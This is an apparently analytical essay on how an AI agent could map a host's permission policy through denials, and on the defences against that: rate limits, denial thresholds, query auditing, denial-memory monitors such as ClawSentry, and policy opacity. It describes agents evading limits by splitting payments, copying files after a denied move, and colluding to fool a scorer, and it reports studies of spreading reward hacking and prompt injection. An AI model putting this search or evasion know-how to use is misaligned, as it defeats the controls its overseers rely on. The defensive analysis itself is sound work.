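A series of k yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2^k ways. If there are more than 2^k possible policies, at least two would produce the same answers, and the questioner could not tell them apart. Ten answers can therefore distinguish at most 1,024 policies, and 20 answers about a million.

For some rules, a questioner can do as well as this formula allows. Suppose a payment limit could be any of 1,024 amounts. Each well-chosen question rules out half of the remaining amounts, so ten answers are enough to find the limit. At one question a minute, that takes ten minutes. To make the search take a year, the host would have to allow only one question every five weeks.

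Denials that give reasons can speed up a search. If each denial named one of 20 rules, every answer could take 21 forms (a permit or one of 20 denials), and three answers could distinguish up to 9,261 cases, compared with eight if each answer were only "permit" or "deny".

A limit on denials slows the search for a threshold, but less than one might expect. If the host cuts off the questioner at the d-th denial, k questions can distinguish at most this many cases:

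C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of k. The same formula solves the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, where each broken egg corresponds to a denial. If the agent is cut off at its third denial, it needs at most 19 questions to find a limit among 1,024 amounts. It needs up to 45 if it is cut off at the second denial, and up to 1,023 if it is cut off at the first.

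These figures assume that a "yes" has no side effects, as with a permission query. If the agent has to attempt real payments, each approved one moves money, and someone will probably notice. However, the agent usually has some idea where the limit is. Companies tend to choose round numbers, so $10,000 is a better guess than $9,731.

### Rules that take ten questions and rules that take a million

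Finding a threshold is quick because amounts have an order, so one answer settles many other cases. If the policy refuses $16,000 for being too large, it will also refuse $17,000. Many rules check values that have no such order.

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies how many questions it takes to learn an unknown rule. A "membership query" is a question about whether one example belongs to an unknown set. For instance, someone who didn't know the rules of poker could ask whether one hand beats another. A policy oracle answers membership queries about whether a tool call belongs to the set of permitted calls.

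The hardest case is a set with a single member. If that member could be any n-digit string of ones and zeros, there are 2^n possibilities, and each "no" rules out only one. In the worst case, the questioner needs 2^n − 1 questions, which is 1,048,575 when n is 20.

Angluin proved that the same problem arises whenever every pair of candidate sets has the same overlap. A policy with one unknown gap can have this form, with each candidate permitting the same ordinary actions plus a different action that nobody intended. If the gap is equally likely to be any of 1,048,576 unrelated actions, an agent with 20 tries has about one chance in 50,000 of finding it.

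Real gaps are usually easier to find than in the worst case. An agent that isn't allowed to move a file doesn't need to ask about a million unrelated actions, because it knows that copying the file has much the same effect. The worst case applies to an agent without that knowledge, so it is a poor guide to how long a language model would take.

Examples can also make a hard rule easy to learn. Some rules permit a call if it meets any one of several sets of conditions, such as "the sender is a manager and the recipient is an employee" or "the file is public and the recipient is a customer". Angluin showed that a questioner can learn such rules efficiently if it can also propose a complete rule and, when the proposal is wrong, receive an example that the proposal gets wrong. With 40 features and 21 sets of conditions, the questioner needs at most 22 proposals and 840 membership queries. If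 the replies are only yes or no, some rules of this size take at least 1,048,575 questions in the worst case.

A policy oracle does not correct an agent's proposed rules, but the agent might find useful examples elsewhere, such as in a log of allowed calls. Angluin showed that random examples, each marked as inside or outside the set being learned, can replace those corrections if the questioner accepts a rule that is very probably almost right. Limiting questions could therefore achieve little if agents can still read such logs.

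The agent doesn't have to learn the whole rule, either. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) analyses a spammer who sends test messages to an account behind a spam filter. The spammer only wants a message that gets through and still sells the product. An agent's position is closer to the spammer's than to a codebreaker's, because the filter's designers would have refused the message if they had seen it.

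Lowd and Meek assumed that the spammer starts with one message the filter blocks and one it lets through. If the filter blocks only messages with a certain combination of features, the spammer can learn the combination with one query per feature. Many filters instead give each word a score and block a message when the total is too high. The number of queries needed to get past these filters also grows manageably with the number of features.

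In one version of the problem, even finding out whether a word can ever affect the filter's decision is computationally very hard, but the spammer can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to a broader family of filters, where the attacker also doesn't need to learn the filter's exact decision boundary.

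Some filters do resist this kind of search. If a filter lets through only two messages and the spammer knows the less useful one, the spammer can find the other only by a lucky guess or by a search that quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows.

Lowd and Meek also tested their method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the simulated spammer could use. These medians exclude the runs in which the search failed to start, which were 16.3% with one filter and 27.6% with the other. More than half of the successful searches found a message that needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. Lowd and Meek had not tried to keep the number of queries low, so a better method could need far fewer.

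The table shows what a rate limit would do to each search:

| Goal of the search | Questions | At one a second | At one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold among 1,024 values | 10 | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |
| A combination of conditions on 20 features, starting from a call that meets it | 20 | 20 seconds | 20 minutes |
| A message that passes a spam filter | 9,000–261,000 (medians) | 2.5 hours to 3 days | 6 days to 6 months |
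| One exception among 1,048,576 unrelated actions | up to 1,048,575 | 12 days | 2 years |

A limit of 100 questions would almost always stop the two long searches but would not affect the two short ones, so a designer relying on a limit needs to know what kind of rule it protects. The same limit would not stop a tracker, which can extract a forbidden statistic from a database in at most six queries.

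### When questioners share what they learn

A rate limit for each account or agent is less effective if questioners share their answers. Online card payments show how guesses can be spread over many places. Ali, Arief and colleagues (2017), in *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?*, studied the payment pages of 400 leading online merchants and found that the sites together enabled a "distributed guessing attack" on a card's security details. Attackers could use the checks meant to validate a customer's details to work them out. The attack would not have been practical if all the sites had made the same checks.

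Each merchant can count only the failed attempts on its own site. An organisation whose agents work through several hosts has the same problem if every host keeps its own count.

Agents can also pool information even when their developers try to keep them apart. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through software they shared. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

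Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. Some ran experiments that risked their own tasks because the results might help the others. A limit on denials relies on an agent having something to lose when the host cuts it off, so it would have little effect on an agent willing to fail for the group. And if each of 1,200 agents may incur 20 denials, the group may incur 24,000.

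METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long run. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR examined, and it was hard to tell how much of their coordination helped. They were also trying to understand a scorer, not an access policy. The incident shows that isolation can fail and that agents may pool what they learn, but not how well they would search a policy together.

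A discovery can spread even if agents don't plan a search together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and told them not to write code to trick the test. Code that tricks the test resembles an unintended permitted action because the automated check accepts it, but the people who wrote the rules would not.

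In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

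These results cover a single type of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But when agents do copy each other, limiting each agent's questions is less effective, because one agent may need many denials to find a gap that others can then use without being denied first.

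A shared rate limit for an organisation's agents would solve some of this if the host knew which accounts belonged together. But it would also let one faulty agent use up the whole allowance.

### What limits cost honest agents

Lower limits interrupt more legitimate work. In Davidovich and colleagues' coding tasks, an agent doing what its user had asked could be denied ten or more times in a single trial.

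The host could reduce this problem by not counting repeated requests. A searching agent learns nothing new from them, and they probably made up most of the network denials in those tasks.

Honest agents also accumulate denials, through false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second language model reviews an agent's riskier actions in place of the user. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, an honest agent would reach 20 denials after about 5,000 actions on average.

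False alarms also tend to come in clusters. An agent that needs an unfamiliar server may need it for several steps, and the classifier may block all of them for the same reason. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would almost never happen at a rate of 0.4%. Anthropic tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about their systems.

### Handing control to a person

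Because a series of denials has several possible causes, a host can ask a person to look into it instead of ending the run. Claude Code's auto mode does this. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it pauses after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Claude Code then asks the user about each action, and auto mode resumes once the user approves one. Users can't change either threshold.

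Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. The total count lasts through the session and resets only when the total limit itself triggers a pause. The consecutive limit therefore catches an agent that is stuck on one obstacle, while the total limit catches an agent whose denials come between successful steps. Twenty denials are plenty to find one threshold in a policy, but far too few to search a million unrelated actions.

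Anthropic describes the limit as a safeguard against an agent that keeps pushing towards something the user wouldn't want. It isn't meant to hide the policy. In most sessions, a denial names the rule the classifier matched, which helps an honest agent choose a safer approach but also reveals more about the policy.

The limit works differently in unattended runs. Anthropic's engineers originally wrote that Claude Code ends such a run when it reaches a threshold. The current documentation says that the blocked action fails and the agent keeps working, unless the operator has set up another way to handle approvals. This prevents a few false alarms from ending a long overnight job, but it also means the thresholds don't stop a search when a person is least likely to notice it.

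Someone who is there to review a request may not read it carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

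Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with its own classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. People may pay more attention to a rare prompt that follows several denials than to the fiftieth routine one, and users do reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve. Listing the recent denials in the prompt would probably help too, as the log of earlier events did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

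Claude Code is stricter about a few actions. In auto mode, the user has two minutes to answer a terminal prompt when a command would delete a critical folder, such as their home directory. If three of these prompts go unanswered, Claude Code refuses further deletions of this kind without asking until the user sends a new message, but the agent can carry on with other work. This approach suits actions that legitimate tasks rarely require, because a mistaken refusal then does little harm.

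## Can auditing the history of requests stop a search?

Query auditing decides whether to answer each query by checking what the answer would reveal when combined with earlier ones, whereas a query budget only limits the number of queries. In the made-up college, an auditor would let a user learn that the five women earn $90,000 in total. It would then refuse to give the total for the four women who are not computer science professors, because subtracting it from $90,000 would reveal Dodd's salary.

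*A Survey of Query Auditing Techniques for Data Privacy* (Nabar, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2008) describes auditing in general as checking whether past actions followed official policy. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish two versions. An offline auditor takes a finished list of queries and answers and works out whether they revealed anything forbidden. An online auditor decides whether to answer each query as it arrives, so only online auditing can prevent a leak. For a host, offline auditing is like reading an agent's log at the end of the day, and online auditing is like checking each tool call before executing it.

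An online auditor can leak information about a secret when it refuses a query, because the user sees the refusal and the refusal may depend on the secret. The obvious design has this problem because it runs the offline check before answering. The system computes the true answer and refuses if giving it would reveal a secret.

### How a refusal reveals a secret

Suppose a database holds five people's test scores, and a user learns that the highest is 10. The user then asks for the highest score among the first four people. If that is also 10, the auditor can safely say so, because any of the four could have it. If it is lower, answering would reveal that the fifth person scored 10, so the auditor refuses. A user who knows how the auditor works will conclude the same thing from the refusal.

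One refusal can reveal several people's numbers. In an example that Shmatikov takes from Kobbi Nissim, a user learns that three numbers add up to 15 and asks for the largest. If the largest were 7, the auditor could answer, because many combinations would fit. The answer would give away a number only if the largest were 5, because then all three would have to be 5. The user can therefore work out all three numbers from a refusal.

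Sometimes a refusal reveals a protected number only when combined with a later answer. In another of Nissim's examples, every number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop users from narrowing any number down to a range one unit wide. A user asks for the sum of the first two numbers and gets a refusal. Both must therefore be between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100, since no other sum would narrow either number down that far. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third numbers. An auditor that doesn't take its own refusals into account allows this query and answers 50. The second number can't be 99 or more, so the first two are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

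Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, reports that attackers could use some earlier auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database. For example, suppose four people have different scores. A user asks for the highest score among all four, then among the first three, then among the first two, and stops at the first refusal. If the auditor refuses the second query, the fourth person has the highest score, and if it refuses the third query, the third person does. When each person is equally likely to have the highest score, this works in half of all groups of four. In a database of 8,000 people, the user would learn the exact scores of about 1,000.

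### Deciding without looking at the answer

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed a remedy in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). Their auditor decides using only what the user already knows. If q₁ to qᵢ are the earlier queries, a₁ to aᵢ are the responses to them and qᵢ₊₁ is the new query, the decision has the form:

decision = f(q₁, …, qᵢ, a₁, …, aᵢ, qᵢ₊₁)

The formula does not include the database itself, so a user could run the same calculation, or "simulate" the auditor, and predict every refusal. A refusal the user could have predicted adds nothing to what they know. In cryptography, an oracle is harmless under the same condition.

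In the example of the five scores, the auditor considers every answer consistent with a highest score of 10. One such answer, a highest score of 8 among the first four people, would reveal that the fifth person scored 10. The auditor therefore refuses the query whatever the real scores are, so the user learns nothing about the fifth person from the refusal.

Another approach lets refusals depend on the data but tracks what they reveal. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes working out everything a user could learn from each refusal and using that in later decisions, for a mixture of query types including sums, maximums and minimums. In the example with numbers from 0 to 100, such an auditor would take into account that the first refusal had already revealed that two numbers were near one end of the range, so it could refuse the second query.

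### What safe refusals cost

A simulatable auditor refuses many queries that would have done no harm. If each of the five people is equally likely to have the highest score, one of the first four has it in 80% of cases. The true answer to the second query is then 10, which exposes nobody. The auditor has to refuse even in these cases, because if it refused only in the other 20%, a refusal would reveal that the fifth person scored 10.

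When the data are yes-or-no values, an auditor may have to refuse every question. Suppose a researcher first asks how many people in a group have a disease. An answer of zero or everyone would reveal each person's status, so an auditor that must refuse whenever some possible answer would expose someone has to refuse this first question.

Kenthapadi's thesis therefore also offers a looser, probabilistic definition of a breach. The auditor considers how much a user's beliefs are likely to change, and no longer refuses a query just because an unlikely answer would reveal the protected information. This makes auditing usable for more kinds of data, though someone has to choose how much change in belief is acceptable.

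Even an auditor that looks at the real answers can have trouble working out what they reveal. Suppose a user has learned these counts:

- One of Ann, Bob and Cara has the disease.
- One of Bob and Dan has it.
- One of Ann and Dan has it.

Ann and Bob must have the same status, since each is the opposite of Dan. They can't both have the disease, because the first count is only 1. So neither has it, and Cara and Dan do. The three counts together reveal all four people's statuses, though no single count reveals anyone's. If the values were profits and losses, which can be any number, the same three totals would fit many combinations.

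This is easy with four people, but Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, so every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. They also found a quick test. If every person, ill or healthy, has a counterpart with the opposite status who appears in exactly the same queries, the counts expose nobody. Swapping the two people's statuses would leave every count unchanged, so a user can't tell which of them is ill. The test rejects many harmless sets of queries. It also uses people's real statuses, so a refusal based on it can reveal information about them.

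### What the user learned elsewhere

An auditor needs information about what the user already knew to work out what a series of answers reveals. In *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data*, Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the example of Bobby, a lecturer who hides his hourly pay. A user who knows that all lecturers earn the same can work it out from the visible pay of Carrie, another lecturer. In a test on made-up tax records, the researchers hid which state people lived in, and a program for repairing incomplete data restored every hidden value from the remaining data.

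Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin (2017) built an auditor that continually estimates what each user believes, described in *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference*. In their example, a patient's chance of lung cancer is 5%, plus 25 percentage points for smoking and 15 for each parent with the disease. Carl smokes, so his chance is at least 30%. If a researcher learns that his mother has lung cancer, it rises to at least 45%, and if his father has it too, it reaches 60%. If the policy says that no outsider may become more than 50% sure that Carl has the disease, the query about his father could break this rule, even though it concerns someone else's records and the researcher may have permission to read them.

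The auditor also has to account for what a researcher can learn from its refusals. If it refused the query only when Carl's father was ill, the researcher could infer the illness from a refusal. Guarnieri and colleagues proved that their system protects secrets from any attacker who fits its model of users' beliefs. The proof doesn't cover a researcher who knows something the model leaves out, such as what Carl's neighbours say about him.

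Answers given to other users are the hardest kind of outside knowledge to account for. One person could ask for the highest of five scores and learn that it is 10, while a second asks for the highest of the first four and learns that it is 8. Neither answer alone reveals the fifth score, but if the two people share their answers, they can work out that it is 10. Pappachan and colleagues assume that users do not share answers, and argue that accounting for sharing would defeat the purpose of giving users different permissions.

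An auditor could pool all users' queries as if one person had asked them. It would then refuse the second query even if the two people had never met, and each researcher's queries would limit which queries the others could get answered. Pooling also undermines the protection of simulatable auditing, because the second person never saw the first query and so could not have predicted the refusal. From the refusal, they can infer that somebody else has asked about an overlapping group.

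### Answering falsely

An auditor that isn't allowed to answer truthfully can lie instead of refusing. Systems studied in controlled query evaluation do one or the other when an answer, combined with what the user knows, would imply a secret. A convincing lie has an advantage over a refusal because the user doesn't notice that anything is missing.

The system has to record its lies and keep later answers consistent with them, which is not always possible. Suppose a company plans to lay off Ann and wants to keep secret who is losing their job, but an employee already knows that it will be either Ann or Bob. If the system says that either one is safe, the employee will conclude that the other is being laid off. Systems usually avoid this by also protecting the statement "Ann or Bob will be laid off", so they deny from the start that either is leaving. That works only if the user does not already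 know that one of them is. Some systems combine lies with refusals for this reason.

If a database sometimes gives false answers, researchers have less reason to trust any of its answers. They don't know how large the errors typically are and can't tell which answers to leave out, so a medical conclusion might rest on an answer made up to protect one patient. Differential privacy also makes answers inaccurate, but the administrator can publish the typical size of the errors, and researchers can allow for them.

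A host could block an agent's payment and report that it had gone through. The agent would probably stop looking for another way to pay. But it would tell the user that the company had paid the invoice, and nobody would know otherwise until the supplier complained. If the agent checked the account balance, the host would have to falsify that too. This might be acceptable in a test environment where nobody relies on the results, but in ordinary work the host would be deceiving the user as well as the agent.

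A host might answer "no" to some permission queries about allowed actions to confuse an agent that is mapping the policy. These false refusals are less dangerous than false permissions, but they would lead honest agents to abandon plans that would have worked. False permissions make little sense, since an agent would discover the truth as soon as it tried the action.

### When a denial influences the next call

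Simulatable auditing also works poorly for a host. It protects data by making decisions that do not depend on the data, but a host often needs the data to decide. AWS's discount rule, for example, depends on the customer's status. A host can instead monitor how the agent uses what a decision reveals.

*Causality Laundering* proposes a monitor for this purpose. In its main example, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, telling it to open a protected system file. The host refuses with "permission denied" rather than "file not found", so the agent can infer that the file exists. It then emails this fact to the attacker. The email contains nothing from the file, so a monitor that only follows data from one call to the next finds no connection between the email and the refused request.

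The fact in this example is almost worthless because nearly every Linux computer has the file. The same method is more useful for learning whether a company holds a disciplinary record on a particular employee, or for testing many files in turn to find out what the policy protects. The paper also cites an experiment by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio in which agents inferred from blocked actions alone that someone was monitoring them. So agents can learn things from denials that nobody meant to tell them.

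Under the paper's definition, an attack occurs when the host denies one action, a later action has an outside effect, no data connects the two, and the later action would have been different without the denial. A monitor can check the first three conditions but not the last, which depends on the model's reasoning, so the proposed monitor uses timing as a substitute. It keeps a graph of the agent's calls and the data they return, adds each denied call, and links it to the next call. It refuses any call with such a link.

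The monitor was tested on three hand-built scenarios. The first was the email about the protected file. In the second, an untrusted email asked for a transfer of $50,000, and the agent passed the request through a text-formatting tool before sending it to the finance department. In the third, a contact record contained a trusted name and an untrusted email address, and the agent wrote to that address. The monitor blocked the final step in all three, and each check took less than a millisecond. A simpler monitor, which checked only whether each value had appeared earlier in the session, missed all three.

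These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but give little evidence of how well it would work in practice. Each scenario isolates a feature that the simpler monitor lacked, and only the first involves a denial. According to the paper, the monitor will block some harmless calls that happen to follow a denial, and it can miss an attack in which the agent acts on a denial only after several other steps. The paper includes no measurement of how many harmless calls the monitor would block.

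False alarms could be very common. The agents in Davidovich and colleagues' coding tasks often ran into denials, and they usually had legitimate work to do next. If a host followed the algorithm literally, a single denial would also halt the agent, because the monitor would refuse the next call, record that refusal as a new denial, and so refuse every call after it. A practical version would presumably apply the rule only to calls that send data out or change something, which are the paper's main concern.

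The threat in all three scenarios is content an attacker has planted, and the paper explicitly excludes malicious users. It does not consider an agent that gets around a denial to finish its own task. If an agent copied a customer file immediately after the host refused to move it, the monitor would block the copy, but only because of the timing. It would also block an agent that responded to the denial by emailing the user for permission.

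### Remembering what the host refused

To stop an agent from getting around a denial, an auditor needs to detect when a new call would produce an effect that the host has already refused. It doesn't need to track what the agent has learned. This is in some ways easier than protecting facts, because a user who has learned Dodd's salary can't unlearn it, while an agent that has found six ways to copy a file has done no harm until one of them works.

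In a database, each refusal may give the user another clue. A refusal may also inform an agent, but if the host records the effects it denies, the refusal also makes similar later calls more suspicious. For example, two payments of $8,000 to one supplier look ordinary, but much less so an hour after the host has refused a payment of $16,000 to the same supplier.

A memory of denials helps only if the host has already refused something. In the vendor-folder test, some agents copied the file without ever attempting the forbidden move, so the memory would have been empty. A clerk or an agent that splits the invoice from the start is never refused either, and only a running total would catch the split.

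A host also has to decide whether a denied permission query counts as a denied attempt. Counting it discourages agents from checking before they act, because an agent that checks comes under more suspicion than one that simply acts. But if denied queries don't count, an agent can use them to explore the policy without adding anything to the memory. The host could record the query but count it against the agent only if the agent then attempts something similar.

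Deciding what counts as "similar" is the hardest part. Suppose a host stops an agent from installing a package in the system folder, and the agent tries its own folder instead. If the host records the denied effect as "installing this package", it will block a legitimate workaround. Recording the effect as "writing to the system folder" will allow the workaround, but also any use of the package that the policy's writers meant to prevent.

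*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with this kind of memory. It sits between an agent and its tools and works with four hosts, including Codex and Claude Code. Before checking a call, the system converts it into a description of the capability requested, the target and the scope. A shell command, a script and a built-in tool that would all delete the same file should produce matching descriptions. The system stores the descriptions of denied calls for the rest of the session and compares each new call with them.

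Fixed rules handle exact repeats and clear matches among destructive actions. When a match between different tools is uncertain, the call goes for closer review to a language model that can read files and the session's history but can't change anything. For the remaining doubtful cases, another model judges only whether the call follows up on something the host has already blocked. It can't allow or refuse the call, but if it finds a match, it sends the call for the closer review.

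The researchers tested ClawSentry on attacks hidden in "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that agents can install. In one benchmark of 155 cases, attacks succeeded 9–15% of the time with ClawSentry, compared with 33.5–49.7% without protection, depending on the agent, in the benchmark's published results. However, most of the system doesn't involve remembering denials. It also inspects each package before the agent uses it and checks individual calls.

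To test the memory's effect, Wang and colleagues switched it off and ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on a sample of 60 cases. Excluding runs with technical problems, attacks succeeded in 7 of 55 runs with the memory (12.7%) and 11 of 57 without it (19.3%). A difference of four attacks could easily be due to chance. They conclude that the memory contributes to the protection, which is plausible, but their experiment is too small to establish it. Removing the inspection of packages raised the success rate more, to 23.7%.

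In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded in 58.3% of cases with no defence, 57.1% with a set of rules that examined each call individually, and 8.6% with ClawSentry. This suggests that checking calls one at a time is a poor defence against such attacks. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from remembering denials, since ClawSentry differs from the rules in several other ways.

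The full ClawSentry system caused little disruption when the skills were harmless. Across four configurations, agents completed an average of 98.7% of 58 ordinary tasks with it and 100% without it. It interfered more with legitimate work when a skill contained an attack. In a sample of 60 such cases, agents finished the legitimate task in 19 cases without ClawSentry and 15 with it. The test ran without human supervision, so the system blocked every call it would otherwise have referred to a person. Agents might have finished more tasks if someone had been available to approve those calls.

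A company can check the history without sending every call to a language model. In another part of the study, fixed rules settled most of the 8,310 calls and other events, 1,036 went to a model for a quick review, and 114 led to a closer investigation. A company could therefore afford a more expensive reviewer than if a model had to examine everything.

None of these tests involved an attacker searching for a way past the system. The benchmark attacks were written without knowledge of ClawSentry's rules, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the policy could try rewording calls until one passed. The tests also don't show how the memory would handle an agent that has no attacker behind it and has merely found its task blocked.

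The memory also lasts for only one session, so an agent that learns of a gap from another agent can use it with no denials on its own record. A host could share the memory among a company's agents, as a database auditor can pool its users' queries. The host would then need a rule for whether a denial one agent received while working on an invoice should count against another agent paying a different invoice from the same supplier.

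## Does hiding the policy help?

A host can use query budgets to limit how many questions an agent asks, and auditing to decide which ones to answer. It can also make each answer less useful through policy opacity, which means withholding the rules, or the reasons for denials, from agents.

### What a host can hide

When a company hides its policy, the agent can't read the rules but still gets a yes or no to each request. This happens whenever an administrator keeps the payment rules in an access-control system and gives the agent only a payment tool.

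A host can tell an agent that the policy forbids a call without revealing which rule or condition was responsible. Some AWS services attach an encoded explanation to a denial, and decoding it requires a separate permission. An administrator with that permission can find out why the request was denied without the user learning it too.

A host can also hide the fact that it has denied anything. When someone requests a web page, the server's reply includes a numeric code, such as 403 for "forbidden" or 404 for "not found". MDN's *403 Forbidden*, a reference page for web developers, explains that a server may send 404 instead of 403 if its owner doesn't want to reveal that the page exists. The official definition of 404, quoted in API Handyman's *Choosing HTTP status codes Series*, also covers a server that "is not willing to disclose" that the page exists. Many developers don't use this option.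 In a Twitter poll about how to answer requests for somebody else's data, 54% of respondents chose 403 and 24% chose 404.

Disguising a refusal as "not found" works well when the secret is a fact, such as whether a company holds a disciplinary record on an employee. The reply reveals nothing as long as the server sends the same one, after the same delay, for records that don't exist.

A refused payment is harder to disguise, because the agent and its user can see that no money moved. Unless it lies about the result, the host can only make the denial look like a technical fault.

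### The case for keeping agents in the dark

The usual argument for opacity is that people who know exactly where a limit lies can stay just inside it. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, apply this argument to agents. Their host, also called KAIJU, asks a language model for a plan and then uses ordinary software to carry out the tool calls. Before each call, the software checks four things:

- whether the tool is on an approved list
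- how much damage the call could do
- how much authority the person or program behind the task has granted
- whether an outside service allows access to the resource

If the call fails any check, the model receives a generic error and can't tell the denial from a broken tool.

Guerin and Guerin argue that most hosts invite probing, because a blocked agent reads the refusal, rewords its command or picks another tool, and tries again. They cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to a defence's visible behaviour broke all twelve defences, most with success rates above 90%. They write that in KAIJU "the model cannot probe or learn the policy boundary".

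They argue this from the design and did not test it. Their experiments compare KAIJU with an ordinary agent on speed, completed queries and correct answers, but none has a model or an attacker look for the limits of the policy. The twelve broken defences relied on training, prompts or filters, so their failure is weak evidence about rules that conventional software enforces.

The claim is too strong in any case, because the model that reviews KAIJU's progress still sees which steps failed. If a payment of $8,000 succeeds and one of $16,000 fails, a generic error is almost as informative as an explicit denial. Technical faults make failures somewhat harder to interpret, but many of them disappear on a second attempt, while a denial persists.

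KAIJU may even encourage workarounds. When a step is denied or otherwise fails, it automatically prompts a language model for a replacement, which can use different parameters or a different tool. It can't ask the user what to do, so it must either find another way or report that it lacks the capability.

The host checks each replacement too, but it can stop only what its rules cover. In one of Guerin and Guerin's examples, the user is allowed to make changes but not deletions, and the host blocks a request to delete a temporary file. If a replacement step emptied the file instead, the host might allow it as an ordinary change.

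### Unpredictable rules

The economics paper *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives a more precise account of when opacity reduces gaming. In its model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. Some workers find the first task easier and others the second, and only the worker knows which. If the employer announces fixed rates of pay, the worker concentrates on the easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove that, within the simple pay schemes they study, no announced rates will make both kinds of worker put effort into both tasks.

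The employer can do better by announcing two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and picking one at random. A worker who dislikes risk then divides their effort more evenly, much as a student who can't predict the exam questions revises the whole syllabus.

A worker who dislikes risk wants higher pay for accepting the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks, doesn't mind risk enough to change their behaviour, or works for an employer who gains little from balanced effort. The random scheme beats every transparent one in some other cases, such as when the worker only slightly prefers one of the tasks.

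The worker in this model knows both formulas and the odds, but cannot learn the outcome in advance by asking questions, because the employer isn't hiding a fixed rule.

A company could do something similar by announcing that a person will review one in ten payments below the $10,000 limit, chosen at random. An agent that split a $16,000 invoice in two would have a 19% chance of at least one review, however well it knew the policy. But the prospect of a review deters an agent only if having a payment rejected has consequences for it. Otherwise, the agent is like the worker who doesn't mind risk.

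### Why fixed rules are poor secrets

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can change a key much faster than it can replace a whole system. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a design can stay secret, but the system's security shouldn't depend on that secrecy.

An access policy usually contains nothing as hard to guess as a cryptographic key. A good key is one of an enormous number of equally likely values, while a payment limit is probably a round number. Even if the limit could be any of 1,024 amounts, an agent could find it with ten allow-or-deny answers by halving the range each time. Language models can also reconstruct many of a policy's rules from a log of its decisions.

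People try to recover secret rules too. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a campaign that collected data from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It also quotes an earlier warning by Hardt and colleagues that outsiders can often learn about a secret rule from the decisions it produces.

Some policies do contain real secrets, such as a list of customers under investigation for fraud. A company has good reason to hide that list, just as the made-up college had good reason to hide Dodd's salary. Hiding the list protects the customers' privacy and the investigation, but doesn't close any gap in the rules.

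### How secrecy can hurt the rule-maker

Ghalme and colleagues study a bank whose loan applicants improve their applications in ways unrelated to repaying a loan, such as holding several credit cards. The bank expects this and sets a stricter cutoff to compensate.

Suppose the bank wants to lend to people whose true score is at least 600, and applicants will inflate their scores by up to 50 points if they think that will get them a loan. The bank sets its cutoff at 650. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone with a true score of 600 or more reaches 650 and nobody else can, so the bank approves exactly the people it wanted.

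Now suppose the bank keeps the cutoff secret, and applicants believe it is 645. Those with true scores from 600 to 644 inflate them to 645, and those with scores from 645 to 649 leave theirs unchanged. The bank refuses them all, so it loses every good customer with a true score below 650 because the applicants' guess was five points too low.

Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the price of opacity:

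price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the bank's rule and f̂ is the applicants' guess at it. The first term is the share of applicants the bank misjudges when they respond to their guess, and the second is the share it misjudges when they respond to the real rule.

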